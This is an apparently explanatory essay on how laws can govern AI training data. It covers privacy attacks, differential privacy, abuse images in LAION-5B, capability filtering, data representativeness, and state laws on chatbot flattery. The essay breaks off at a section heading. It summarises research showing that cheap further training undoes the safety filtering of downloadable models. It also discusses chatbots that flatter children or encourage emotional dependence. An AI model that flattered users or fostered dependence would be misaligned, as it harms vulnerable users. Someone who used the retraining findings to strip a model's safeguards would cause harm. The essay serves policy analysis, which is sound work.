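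These attacks work poorly against large pretrained models. Michael Duan and colleagues found in 2024 that the attacks barely beat guessing in most settings on language models of up to 12 billion parameters. In 2025 Jamie Hayes and colleagues scaled up the stronger version to models of up to a billion parameters. In practical settings, the attack ranked a random member above a random non-member less than 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. One likely reason is that pretraining uses each passage only a few times among billions of others. The attack is easier when a clinic fine-tunes a model by going over the same few thousand letters many times.

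*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (Domingo-Ferrer, 2025) argues that EU regulation wrongly treats releasing a model as about as risky as releasing its training data. Suppose Alice uses an attack to find out whether her neighbour Neil is in the training data, and learns that the data include a record with his age, job and postcode. Unless the data cover the whole population, the record could belong to someone else with the same characteristics, so Neil can plausibly deny that it is his. If the data do cover everyone, Alice learns nothing from finding him there, and she can infer his income only if all the matching records have similar incomes.

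Domingo-Ferrer also doubts that attackers can reconstruct whole records by testing guesses. A record with 64 bits of information would take as many guesses as a random 64-bit cryptographic key. Differential privacy, the usual defence, can lower a model's accuracy by ten percentage points or more.

The argument about membership is good, and the weak results of attacks against pretrained models support it. The argument about reconstruction is less convincing for language models, because the model produces a memorised passage token by token from a prompt, so an attacker doesn't have to guess it. Domingo-Ferrer acknowledges that researchers have extracted training text from language models, but suspects that some tests exaggerate the danger because they plant random strings in the data and then look for them. Unusual records like these are the easiest to detect.

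But the EDPB's test has to hold for "any" person in the data, including unusual people such as a patient with a rare disease. Plausible deniability is also a weaker protection than the Board asks for. If Alice is 90% sure of a neighbour's diagnosis, being able to deny it does little to protect the neighbour. Domingo-Ferrer also concedes an exception when everyone in the training data has the same disease, because learning that Neil is in the data then reveals that he has it. This exception covers many medical models.

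### Fewer data and fewer copies

Data minimisation is the GDPR principle closest to an instruction about training. It gives the clinic fairly clear guidance. The model needs to learn to write a letter about a change of medication, and it can learn that from letters without names, addresses or record numbers. The clinic can leave out the psychiatric files altogether if the model will never write about them.

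The principle gives much less guidance for a general-purpose model. If the purpose is to answer questions about anything, almost any text is relevant to it. To limit this, the EDPB expects developers to describe the type of model, its expected functions and what they already know about how people will use it. Regulators should also ask whether the developer could have achieved its purpose in a less intrusive way. That test would justify leaving out a site that publishes home addresses, but a developer can't use it to work out how many personal blogs are enough.

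People can still be identified in data after their names are removed. In 1997 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney identified the governor of Massachusetts in medical records that had no names by matching sex, postcode and date of birth with the voter register. A draft guide from NIST (2023), the US standards institute, describes the case and cites Sweeney's estimate that the combination of those three details is unique for 87% of the US population. Free text often contains many more such details.

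Removing duplicates from training data takes few resources and can improve privacy considerably. Katherine Lee and colleagues found a 61-word passage that occurred more than 60,000 times in one widely used web dataset. Models they trained on deduplicated data produced memorised text about a tenth as often. Nikhil Kandpal, Eric Wallace and Colin Raffel found that a model generated a passage that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. Developers also have a commercial reason to deduplicate, since training on copies wastes computing power.

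Deduplication doesn't protect a letter that appears only once in the training data, or an address that appears on five websites in five different sentences. It also comes with no guarantee, so after filtering and deduplicating, a developer has only test results to show that a particular person's data are safe.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, the limit on how much any one record can change the result of training, does come with a guarantee. Formally, a randomised training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for every set S of possible trained models,

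Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget. The smaller it is, the less the record can matter. δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for cases in which the limit fails.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance, or odds of 1 to 1, that the clinic trained on a certain letter. The observer then gets the model, with all its weights, and runs the best possible attack. If we ignore δ, the odds can grow by a factor of at most e^ε. With ε = 2, this factor is about 7.4, so the odds rise to at most 7.4 to 1, a probability of 88%.

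| ε | Odds grow at most | From 50% to at most | From 1% to at most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.6 times | 62% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 88% | 6.9% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 99.97% | 97% |

At ε = 8, the guarantee allows an attacker to become nearly certain, though this is an upper limit and known attacks usually do much worse. But a developer who relies on the weakness of known attacks is again relying on tests rather than on the guarantee.

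NIST stresses that even a small ε doesn't stop people from drawing conclusions about someone from other people's data. If the clinic's model learns from thousands of letters that doctors prescribe a certain drug almost only for HIV, anyone who sees that drug in a patient's bag can use the model to guess the diagnosis. They could guess it just as well if the patient's letters had never been in the training data.

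### How DP-SGD works

The standard method for training a neural network this way is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD, which Martín Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016. Ordinary training computes a gradient, a list of numbers giving the direction and amount by which the examples would move every weight, and then changes the weights accordingly. DP-SGD limits what one example can contribute and then hides that contribution in noise:

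1. Draw a batch of examples at random, giving each example the same small chance of selection.
2. Compute a separate gradient g for each example in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient. If its length ‖g‖ is greater than a fixed limit C, shrink it to length C. With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8), while (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5 and stays as it is.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add to every coordinate a random number from a normal distribution with standard deviation σC. Divide by the batch size and update the weights.
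5. Record the privacy cost. An accounting program calculates the total ε so far from σ, the chance of selection and the number of steps, and training stops before the total exceeds the budget.

A pattern that occurs in thousands of examples pushes the weights in the same direction thousands of times, so its combined effect is detectable despite the noise. A phone number that occurs in only one example gives a single push of length at most C, which the noise hides.

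VaultGemma, which Google trained in this way from the start, needed enormous batches. It has about a billion weights, and Google set σ to 0.614. Noise on a billion coordinates has a total length of about 0.614 × √1,000,000,000 ≈ 19,000 times C. An average batch had 518,000 sequences of text, whose clipped gradients could total at most 518,000 times C, so common patterns could stand out from the noise. With a batch of 1,000, the noise would have been 19 times as long as the largest possible signal.

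The mathematical proof behind differential privacy holds only if the code is correct, so an inspector has to check the code carefully. NIST warns that the technique is "difficult to get right and easy to get wrong", and compares it to cryptography.

### Protection per sequence or per person

The guarantee protects one "record", which the developer defines. For VaultGemma, a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, roughly two pages of text. But the GDPR protects people, and one person can appear in many sequences.

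If each record has a guarantee of ε, a person with k records has a guarantee of only kε. Someone whose data appears in four of VaultGemma's sequences therefore has ε = 4 × 2 = 8, which in the table allows an observer's confidence to rise from 50% to 99.97%. With ten sequences, the odds can grow by a factor of e^20, or about 485 million. The δ term grows as well, and at thirteen sequences it exceeds 1, so this simple calculation no longer gives any guarantee. Better calculations for DP-SGD give somewhat stronger limits, as *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) notes, but the protection still weakens with each additional sequence.

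Even a person who isn't famous can appear in several training sequences. The VaultGemma Team reports that its training mixture could contain the same document up to seven times, though usually fewer than three, and that the guarantee treats the copies as separate records. A single web page about someone could therefore raise that person's ε from 2 to 14 in the worst case. In Google's announcement of the model, also titled *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) write that the model has essentially not learned a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally provide a fact that occurs in many. That is desirable for the capital of France, but it is a failure when the fact is a stalking victim's address that appears on twenty websites. The model's ε of 2 does not reveal this failure.

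A developer can instead make the person the unit of protection, for example by averaging all of a user's examples into one gradient before clipping, so that a user with 500 messages has no more influence than a user with one. Sinha and McKenna agree that this is better when the developer knows which data belong to which user. On the open web nobody knows that, and the person a page describes is often not the person who wrote it. The clinic can match letters to patients because every letter has a patient number. Differential privacy therefore fits the GDPR's aims much better when a company fine-tunes on its own customers' records than when a developer pretrains on the web.

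### What the protection costs

VaultGemma was the largest open model that anyone had pretrained entirely with differential privacy when Google released it in September 2025. It has one billion parameters, with ε at most 2 and δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The VaultGemma Team compared it with an ordinary Gemma model of the same size and with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019:

| Model | School science (ARC-Easy) | Plausible continuations (HellaSwag) | General knowledge (TriviaQA) |
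| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VaultGemma 1B | 51.8 | 39.1 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 71.3 | 61.0 | 39.8 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 51.1 | 47.9 | 6.0 |

Google says private training produces models about as good as ordinary models from five years earlier. The comparison with Gemma 3 probably somewhat overstates how much private training lowers quality, because VaultGemma uses the data and older training recipe of Gemma 2. The largest loss is in general knowledge, as expected from a method that suppresses rare facts.

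In return, the team detected no memorisation in the 50-token test. Testing alone would have been weaker evidence than the proof. By the same calculation as for the clinic's chatbot, finding no memorisation in a million random samples is still consistent with a rate of three per million. Google's 13 trillion training tokens make about 12.7 billion sequences, so about 38,000 of them could be memorised. The proof doesn't depend on sampling, though it covers only single sequences.

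In September 2026, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues reported a second drawback in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. To test whether private models state more falsehoods, they fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, some of them about AI products that did not exist when its developers pretrained it. They then had it write articles on those products and used another model to check each claim against the original article.

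After ordinary fine-tuning, 37.7% of the claims were correct, compared with 33.8% with differential privacy at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The last figure is slightly below GPT-J's 32.9% without fine-tuning. These differences are small, and the one at ε = 16 was not statistically significant for every measure. Human checkers found a wider gap. Among the better articles, the original supported 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of the private model's at ε = 16.

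The private model invented details to fill gaps in what it had learned, rather than leaving them out. Ramesh and colleagues attribute this to the noise, which spreads probability over more of the possible next words, including wrong ones. They also found that VaultGemma is less factual than ordinary Gemma models. A letter that gives a patient the wrong dose is worse than most leaks, and accuracy is also a data-protection principle, so these errors are a problem for a privacy regulator.

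No larger privately pretrained model appears to have followed. Google's later work, presented in Sinha's *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (2026), applies the same software to fine-tuning on a company's own data. This does not protect whatever the model learned in pretraining, as the VaultGemma Team had warned. Because Article 25 takes cost and the state of the art into account, it is hard to argue that it now requires differential privacy for pretraining a general chatbot if the result would be five years out of date. The argument is much stronger for a clinic that wants to train on patients' letters and has few other ways to show that the letters are safe.

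### A theorem about singling out

In *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out* (2020), Aloni Cohen and Kobbi Nissim proved a partial answer to the question of whether using differential privacy satisfies the GDPR. The GDPR's preamble mentions "singling out" as one way to identify a person but doesn't define it, so they first had to define it mathematically.

In Cohen and Nissim's definition of singling out, an attacker sees something computed from n people's records and tries to write a description that fits exactly one of them. An attacker can often do this by luck, without seeing any data. In a group of 365 people, for example, the description "born on 30 April" fits exactly one person about 37% of the time. They therefore count only descriptions so specific that they would almost never fit anyone in the group by chance. A method prevents singling out if no attacker has more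 than a negligible probability of finding such a description.

Cohen and Nissim proved that differentially private methods meet this standard when ε is a fixed constant and δ is small enough. Another popular method, k-anonymity, does not. It blurs details such as age and postcode until each record looks the same as at least k − 1 others, but they showed that an attacker could still single someone out about 37% of the time. In their 2014 guidance, EU regulators treated k-anonymity as removing the risk of singling out and were less sure about differential privacy. In 2024, the EDPB was still telling regulators to use that guidance.

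The theorem covers only part of the legal question. Regulators also ask whether someone can link records or infer facts about a person, and Cohen and Nissim present protection against singling out as necessary but not sufficient for anonymity. They also assume that each record is drawn independently from a population. That is reasonable for a table of patients, but sequences of web text often duplicate one another or describe the same person.

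### Who chooses epsilon?

Neither the GDPR nor the EDPB's opinion gives a value for ε. A developer could train with ε = 50, where the guarantee is practically worthless, and truthfully tell a regulator that it used differential privacy.

NIST has come closest to a standard with *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), its final guide to judging such statements. In the 2023 draft, NIST treated the guarantee as meaningless without both ε and the unit of privacy, and called the draft a first step towards a standard that would prescribe parameters. Gary Howarth, a co-author, said in NIST's announcement of the final version, "There is no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness."

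That is true, which is why somebody should set a maximum for particular uses. A reasonable start would be to require every developer that relies on differential privacy to state ε, δ and the unit, and to work out what they mean for a person with, say, ten records.

For models without a mathematical guarantee, regulators need good attack tests. In 2025 France's data protection authority, the CNIL, began the PANAME project with the national cybersecurity agency and research partners to build a software library, at least partly open source, for testing whether models leak personal data. Each developer currently picks its own attacks, so two developers that report no leaks may have run quite different tests. A common library would make their results comparable, as long as the CNIL kept adding new attacks.

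### Would the planned GDPR changes help?

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of an "omnibus" law separate from the one that postponed the AI Act's deadlines. EU governments agreed on their version on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. A new Article 88bis would let companies rely on "legitimate interest", rather than consent, to process personal data for developing and running AI. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) points out that many developers already rely on this basis for training, but that its legality is disputed.

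The governments rejected a change that could have mattered more for the anonymity test. The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, so that information would not always count as personal just because someone could identify a person from it. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council kept the existing definition. A narrower definition could have allowed more companies to argue that the models they hold are anonymous.

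Another proposed change deals with sensitive data, such as health details, that end up in a training set although the developer doesn't need them. The Commission's slides in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2026) describe a limited, conditional exemption for such data. Some exemption is probably unavoidable for models trained on web text, since no filter catches every mention of an illness.

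Max Schrems, founder of the Austrian privacy group noyb, calls the plan a "digital expropriation" in noyb's *AI*. The group argues that Article 88bis would in practice put AI companies' profits ahead of people's rights, and that the safeguards the Council added only repeat existing duties. If noyb is right about the safeguards, the new article would determine whether a developer may train on personal data but add no rules on how to do it. Article 25 and the anonymity test would still govern deduplication, attack tests and the choice of ε.

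The text may still change. Parliament must agree on its own position before negotiations can start. In *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, Ströbele Romero (2026) described its political camps as still far apart in early October. KIberblick, citing Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), expects Parliament's position in February 2027.

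## What do the laws require of the training data?

Data minimisation limits how much personal data a developer may train on, and other rules govern what the data contain. Australia requires some AI services to detect child sexual abuse material in training data. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to use data that represent the people those systems affect. Developers can measure how well they detect abuse material and how representative their data are, but neither law sets a level they must reach.

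### The abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a public list of about 5.85 billion links to images on the web, each with a caption. The German non-profit LAION released it in 2022, and developers used parts of it to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that at least 3,226 entries pointed to suspected child sexual abuse material. Outside organisations confirmed about a thousand of these.

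LAION had tried to filter out illegal content before releasing LAION-5B. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) mention searching for keywords and comparing images with hashes, or digital fingerprints, of known abuse images as two methods of cleaning the dataset. Neither method catches a new image with an innocent caption.

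A spot check would probably have missed the problem too. Only about one in 1.8 million entries was on Thiel's list, so an inspector who opened a million at random would have had a 58% chance of finding none.

LAION took the list offline and in August 2024 published a version without 2,236 of the links. By then developers had already trained models on the original, and removing the links did not change those models' weights. This is a good reason to impose a duty on developers that covers the data before training starts.

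### Australia's standard

Australia made such checks compulsory for some services a year after Thiel's report. The eSafety Commissioner's *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024) has been in force since December 2024. It has special rules for "high impact" generative AI services, which let users generate material with a machine learning model and could produce pornography or material that Australia refuses to classify. A service is exempt if its controls make the risk of such use "immaterial". Providers of the other services must, at a minimum:

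- prevent users from generating child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material;
- test their models regularly for this risk, and adjust them promptly;
- make the model's outputs distinguishable from other material;
- warn Australian users who look for abuse images, and direct them to places where they can report material or get help;
- automatically detect child sexual abuse material in training data, prompts and outputs, and take appropriate action.

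Only the last item mentions training data, and it does not set a required detection rate. Whether an action is "appropriate" depends partly on whether it is proportionate to the risk, given the service's scale and reach. A developer that checks its images against a hash list can argue that it has complied, even though hash lists contain only images that people have already found and verified.

A provider can also use the exemption to avoid the duty to check its training data. If its output filters make the risk immaterial, it falls outside the category the duty covers.

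The standard may also fail to cover the companies that hold the training data. A service that supplies pretrained models for businesses to build into their own products counts as an "enterprise" service, and the duties listed above don't apply to that class. The business that buys the model may well have these duties, but it has never seen the training data. Under a note in the standard, a provider that can't see or control enough of its model has to rely on whatever other measures it has. The clinic that buys a language model is in much the same position under Article 25 of the GDPR.

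### What AI companies promised

Several large developers have promised more than Australia requires. In April 2024, the US child-protection non-profit Thorn and the responsible-technology group All Tech Is Human launched Safety by Design principles that they had written with some of these developers. Eleven companies have committed to the principles, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

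The signatories agreed to avoid data with a known risk of containing abuse material, to remove any such material they find, and to report confirmed cases to the authorities. They also agreed to address the risk of training image, video and audio models on pictures of children together with adult sexual content, even if every picture is legal. The Australian duty on training data covers only abuse material.

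Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI Annual Progress Report* (2025) collects what the companies reported for the year to April 2025. Google found some abuse material while preparing training datasets in 2025 and reported it to the US clearinghouse for such cases, so the problem did not end with LAION-5B. Anthropic, whose models did not generate images, was still setting up hash matching. Meta filters its datasets unless humans have fully reviewed them or they come from a platform that Meta believes does its own screening. Meta relies partly on a platform's public statements to judge whether it does.

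These reports, which Thorn did not audit, contain very little on how much the filters miss. Metaphysic, which makes video models for film studios, said its detector for sexual content was about 95% accurate and admitted that its age-estimation tools did worse. Mistral AI declined to publish performance figures. It reported auditing 100% of its datasets, but Thorn adds in a footnote that the figure refers to a general nudity filter, which can miss abuse images. OpenAI's entry on training data is one sentence long. Amazon, Microsoft and Stability AI pointed to reports they had already published.

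### Does filtering keep a model ignorant?

Researchers have tested filtering more thoroughly on scientific knowledge, where they can measure success with exam questions. This work matters for regulation because the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models lists data filtering as a possible safety measure.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They wanted the models to lack knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and used a public set of fairly harmless questions as a stand-in for that knowledge. They used a program to search every document for terms on a blocklist, and removed the pretraining documents that contained at least two, about 8% of the total. For the last stage of training, they also tried a milder version that used a small classifier to pick out harmless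 documents among those flagged and keep them. Filtering added less than 1% to the compute used.

The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to rate each possible answer separately, and the researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities. When the researchers then tried to teach them the missing material, the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. This was over ten times as much training as models with safeguards added after pretraining could resist.

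In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data rather than whole documents, because a model can learn from fragments. OpenAI's GPT-2, for example, picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English web pages. They tested the method on medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the equivalent unfiltered model used about one-thirtieth of the computing power.

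Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also used the removed documents in training. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that increased the model's prediction error on medical text. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested filtering on models that predict protein sequences, whose developers already use filtering as a safeguard.

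| Experiment | Largest model | Removed | Further training needed to undo it | Effect on other abilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Documents related to biological threats | Models resisted up to 300 million tokens | None observed |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medical tokens | Ten times as much as after a leading unlearning method | No noticeable loss outside medicine |
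| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Medical documents, plus active suppression | 2.1 million tokens, against 0.1 million for filtering alone | Small in general, larger in biology |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Viral proteins | At most about $80 of computing time | Almost none on other proteins |

All four teams found that filtering works, and the three that compared model sizes found that it works better in larger models. This is encouraging because commercial models are much larger than any the teams tested.

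How long the effect lasts is much less clear. Glarou and Jaggi undid ordinary filtering with 100,000 tokens, about the length of a short novel, whereas O'Brien and colleagues used thousands of times as much text. One likely reason for the difference is that Glarou and Jaggi measured how well the model predicts medical articles, which improves as soon as it picks up their style, while O'Brien and colleagues measured whether it answers questions correctly. A regulator that asked for "durable" filtering without specifying a measure would get results it could not compare.

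Undoing the filtering is also cheap in absolute terms for someone who already has suitable text. Maiwald and colleagues estimate the cost for *Deep Ignorance* at less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues had already argued that getting the text is the hard part, because the questions and documents they used cost more than $200,000 to produce. That may deter an amateur, but not a well-funded group with its own experts. Filtering the training data protects better when a model stays on the developer's servers and outsiders can't train it further. But developers need it most for models that anyone can download, because users can delete any filters placed around those models.

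Filtering seems to work for facts but not for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues point to two other teams that removed toxic and otherwise harmful text, and whose models were sometimes easier to trick after safety training than unfiltered ones. O'Brien's team suspects that a model needs to have seen some abusive language to avoid it, whereas precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents. Rathi and Radford didn't find a similar problem in medicine, where their filtered models learned to refuse questions better than unfiltered ones did. If O'Brien's team is right, a duty to filter could keep a recipe out of a model, but wouldn't stop a chatbot from encouraging a distressed user.

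Developers also have a commercial reason to filter narrowly. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, 2026) found that, with enough computing power, not filtering out low-quality text worked best. The study did not test safety filters, but its result suggests that even text that seems worthless has some value to a developer running short of data.

### Clean data, unwanted output

An image generator that has seen photographs of horses and paintings by Van Gogh can produce a horse in Van Gogh's style, even if its training data contained no such picture. Image generators are useful largely because they can combine concepts in this way. But the same ability lets a model produce illegal images even if every image in its training data was legal, so the signatories of the Thorn principles promised to address datasets that contain both pictures of children and adult sexual content.

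Creţu and colleagues tested whether developers could solve the problem by removing all pictures of children from the training data. The best of more than 20 automatic detection methods found 94% of them, which would leave millions in a dataset of billions of images. In tests that used a harmless substitute for abuse images, this filtering gave limited protection to models on a company's servers and none to models that people can download. Even a perfect filter would not protect a downloadable model, because users can train it further. The filtered models also became worse at harmless requests. For example, they were less likely to draw a playground when asked for one.

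Language models have a similar limit. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt, as it could be if the model searched the web. A duty on training data therefore can't replace a duty on outputs. The EU's ban on AI systems that generate abuse images applies to what a system can produce, whatever its training data contained. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2026 as the date the ban took effect.

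### What does "sufficiently representative" mean?

Article 10 of the AI Act covers the data that developers use to train, validate and test a high-risk system. The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete in view of the system's purpose. The Commission's 2021 proposal did not include "sufficiently" or "to the best extent possible", so it set a standard that no real dataset meets.

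The words "to the best extent possible" apply only to errors and gaps. A company that did what it could to correct its records has an excuse for the mistakes that remain, but its data must be representative enough regardless of its efforts.

Data can also be "free of errors" and still teach a model to discriminate. Suppose a company trains a model on its past hiring decisions. If a manager rejected someone in 2019 out of prejudice, the record of that rejection is still correct, and a model can learn the prejudice from such records. A separate paragraph of Article 10 requires developers to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and to take measures against them.

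"Sufficiently representative" could mean that the data match the population. Suppose 0.5% of the people who apply for a certain kind of job are deaf, and the company tests its model on 2,000 applications in exactly that proportion:

| Applicants | Number tested | Wrong decisions | Measured error rate | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deaf | 10 | 1 | 10% | 0.3% to 44.5% |
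| Hearing | 1,990 | 100 | 5% | 4.1% to 6.1% |

The dataset matches the population perfectly, but the company still knows almost nothing about how well the model works for deaf applicants. The model may work better for them than for everyone else, or it may get nearly half of their applications wrong. The group's small size also causes a problem in training, because mistakes about deaf applicants hardly affect an objective such as overall accuracy.

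To measure an error rate of around 10% to within three percentage points, the company needs about 1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.03² ≈ 384 deaf applicants. Since only 0.5% of applicants are deaf, it would have to collect almost 77,000 applications to find that many. It would be much cheaper to look for 384 deaf applicants specifically and test them alongside the 1,990 others, but then deaf applicants would make up 16% of the test set, so the data would no longer match the population.

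The article's wording supports the second approach. It requires "appropriate statistical properties", including for the groups the company will use the system on, and it allows a combination of datasets to meet the requirement. The company can keep one dataset that matches the population, to estimate overall performance, and another with enough people from each group to compare error rates. The article doesn't specify which groups to compare or how precise the comparison must be. Groups also shrink quickly when a company combines categories, as with deaf women over 50.

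Many companies don't do this systematically. Wang and Groth note that engineers often run tests on subgroups with improvised scripts that are hard to reproduce. An inspector may therefore be unable to confirm a comparison even when the company made one.

### Collecting sensitive data to correct bias

To compare error rates for deaf and hearing applicants, the company has to know who is deaf. Under the GDPR's data minimisation principle, it should not collect this information if it can screen applications without it. Disability is also health data, a special category that the GDPR prohibits companies from processing unless an exception applies. A company that follows the GDPR cautiously may therefore never find out that its model makes more errors for deaf applicants.

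The AI Act originally made an exception in Article 10(5), but only for providers of high-risk systems. In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus replaced it with a broader Article 4a. In *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the law firm Cuatrecasas describes the new article as a legal basis for using sensitive data "on an exceptional basis" to detect and correct bias. According to Orrick, it covers AI models and systems generally, but the processing must be strictly necessary. A company has to consider non-sensitive or synthetic data first. If these aren't adequate, it must pseudonymise the sensitive data, control access to it, limit sharing and delete it in good time.

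This is a sensible compromise. The company needs several hundred records for a test and does not need to keep them in its recruitment files, so it can learn a lot without building a permanent register of deaf applicants. Synthetic data are a poor substitute, because invented applications reflect only what their author already believes about how deaf people write applications.

Applicants may not want to tell an employer about a disability, and those who do may differ from those who don't. The deletion rule also makes it harder to recheck a model after it changes. If the company deletes the records after correcting the model and fine-tunes it again a year later, it has to find several hundred deaf applicants again to check that the correction still works.

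Orrick also points out that Article 4a doesn't require anyone to look for bias. Developers of high-risk systems will have that obligation under Article 10. Article 4a now allows the developer of a general chatbot to use data on ethnicity to test whether the chatbot treats people differently, but it doesn't require the test.

### What can a public summary show?

Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training, but these developers face no equivalent of Article 10. In the summary template the Commission published in July 2025, developers state the types of data and their approximate size, name the main public datasets and the web domains they took the most content from, and disclose whether they used data from their own users or from other AI models. They also describe in general terms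 how they removed illegal content.

The summary helps a publisher find out whether a developer copied its website, and it would have shown which companies trained on LAION-5B. But it doesn't include any measure of how well a filter worked. Suppose two developers each want to exclude 100,000 documents from their training data. One developer's filter catches 99,000 of them and the other's catches 60,000. Both can truthfully write that they used keyword lists and automatic classifiers, although one model trained on 1,000 of the documents and the other on 40,000.

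Developers' own technical reports are often no more informative. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed what leading developers had published about filtering by mid-2025 and found no precise account of what the developers had removed, how much, or how they had checked the result. The safety filtering passage in the more recent *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists duplicates, personal data and sexual content among the material removed, but gives no quantities or error rates. Developers must also keep a more detailed description of their data and filtering methods for the EU's AI Office under the AI Act, but even a full description of a method doesn't show how much it missed.

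A regulator could ask for that number directly. To measure it, the developer would hide a few thousand known examples in the data, run the filter and count how many it caught. The developer would then test the finished model on the subject, as in the experiments above. China's regulators already require developers to check samples of their training data.

This test is harder for abuse images because a developer can't lawfully collect them to plant in its own data. An authorised child-protection organisation could instead withhold part of its hash list from the developer and compare that part with the images left after filtering. Any matches would show how many known images the filter had missed, but the check wouldn't detect new images.

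## Can a law govern what a model is rewarded for?

Filtering training data can keep some facts out of a model, but it seems to have little effect on its behaviour. Developers shape behaviour such as flattery mostly through rewards. In 2026 several US states passed laws against chatbots that flatter children or encourage them to depend on a machine for emotional support. The main laws ban certain outputs or require "reasonable measures" to prevent them. They don't regulate the training reward itself, so each company has to decide what to change in training.

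### What the states enacted

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts twelve states with laws on companion chatbots by September. Most cover chatbots that hold human-like conversations and can keep up a relationship with a user over time. California and New York then added stricter rules for minors.

California's SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, became law on 10 September 2026, and most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027. The final text (CalMatters, 2026) defines an operator as a company that makes a companion chatbot available to users. Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, an operator must document a risk assessment that summarises the results of any evaluation of each "covered harm" and describes the methods. An operator that used only public benchmarks must justify running no other tests. All operators must also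 take measures that "reasonably mitigate" the risks they identified.

Covered harms include physical and financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious intrusions on privacy, and unlawful discrimination. Flattery is on a separate list of fourteen behaviours that operators must take reasonable measures to prevent in conversations with children. The list also includes claiming to be conscious, simulating romantic interest, and encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. A company could therefore assess the risk of severe psychological harm without reporting how often its chatbot flatters anyone.

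The New York State Senate's S9051B, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), is blunter and takes effect sooner, on 1 January 2027. It lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features" that operators may not provide to minors. One is a design feature that, "at any point" in an interaction, generates outputs that "engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user". The act doesn't define flattery or sycophancy, and it makes no exception for mild flattery or for a company that tried to prevent it. It also covers general chatbots, and a company must apply the restrictions to adults too unless it has checked their age by a permitted method.

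The maximum penalty is $25,000 per violation, but the act doesn't specify how to count violations. Suppose a chatbot sends a million replies a day to minors in New York, and one in 10,000 is flattering. If a court counted each flattering reply as a violation, the maximum penalty would grow by $2.5 million a day.

| State | Wording closest to flattery or dependence | What the operator must do | Duties begin |
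| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California | "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context"; encouraging reliance for emotional support | Take reasonable measures to prevent it | July 2027 |
| New York | "flattery or sycophancy" | Not provide it to minors | January 2027 |
| Connecticut | Encouraging self-harm, among other harms | Take measures that "meet or exceed industry standards" | January 2027 |
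| Colorado | Statements that simulate emotional dependence | Take reasonable measures to prevent them | January 2027 |

Engineers can meet some of these laws' other requirements with ordinary code. In California, operators must by default switch off push notifications for children and limit use to one hour per session and two hours per day. New York's act classes flattery as a feature too, but engineers can't switch it off in the same way.

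California's legislators dropped a definition of "sycophantic" that would have given inspectors a reason to ask whether a model's training reward included engagement. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) analyses the June draft, in which the word meant validating a user's preferences "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement". Sycophancy was excessive if it was likely to impair the user's autonomy or choices. The final test is only whether praise is out of proportion, which is easier to judge from a transcript but gives inspectors less reason to look at training.

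### "Capable of" and "optimizing"

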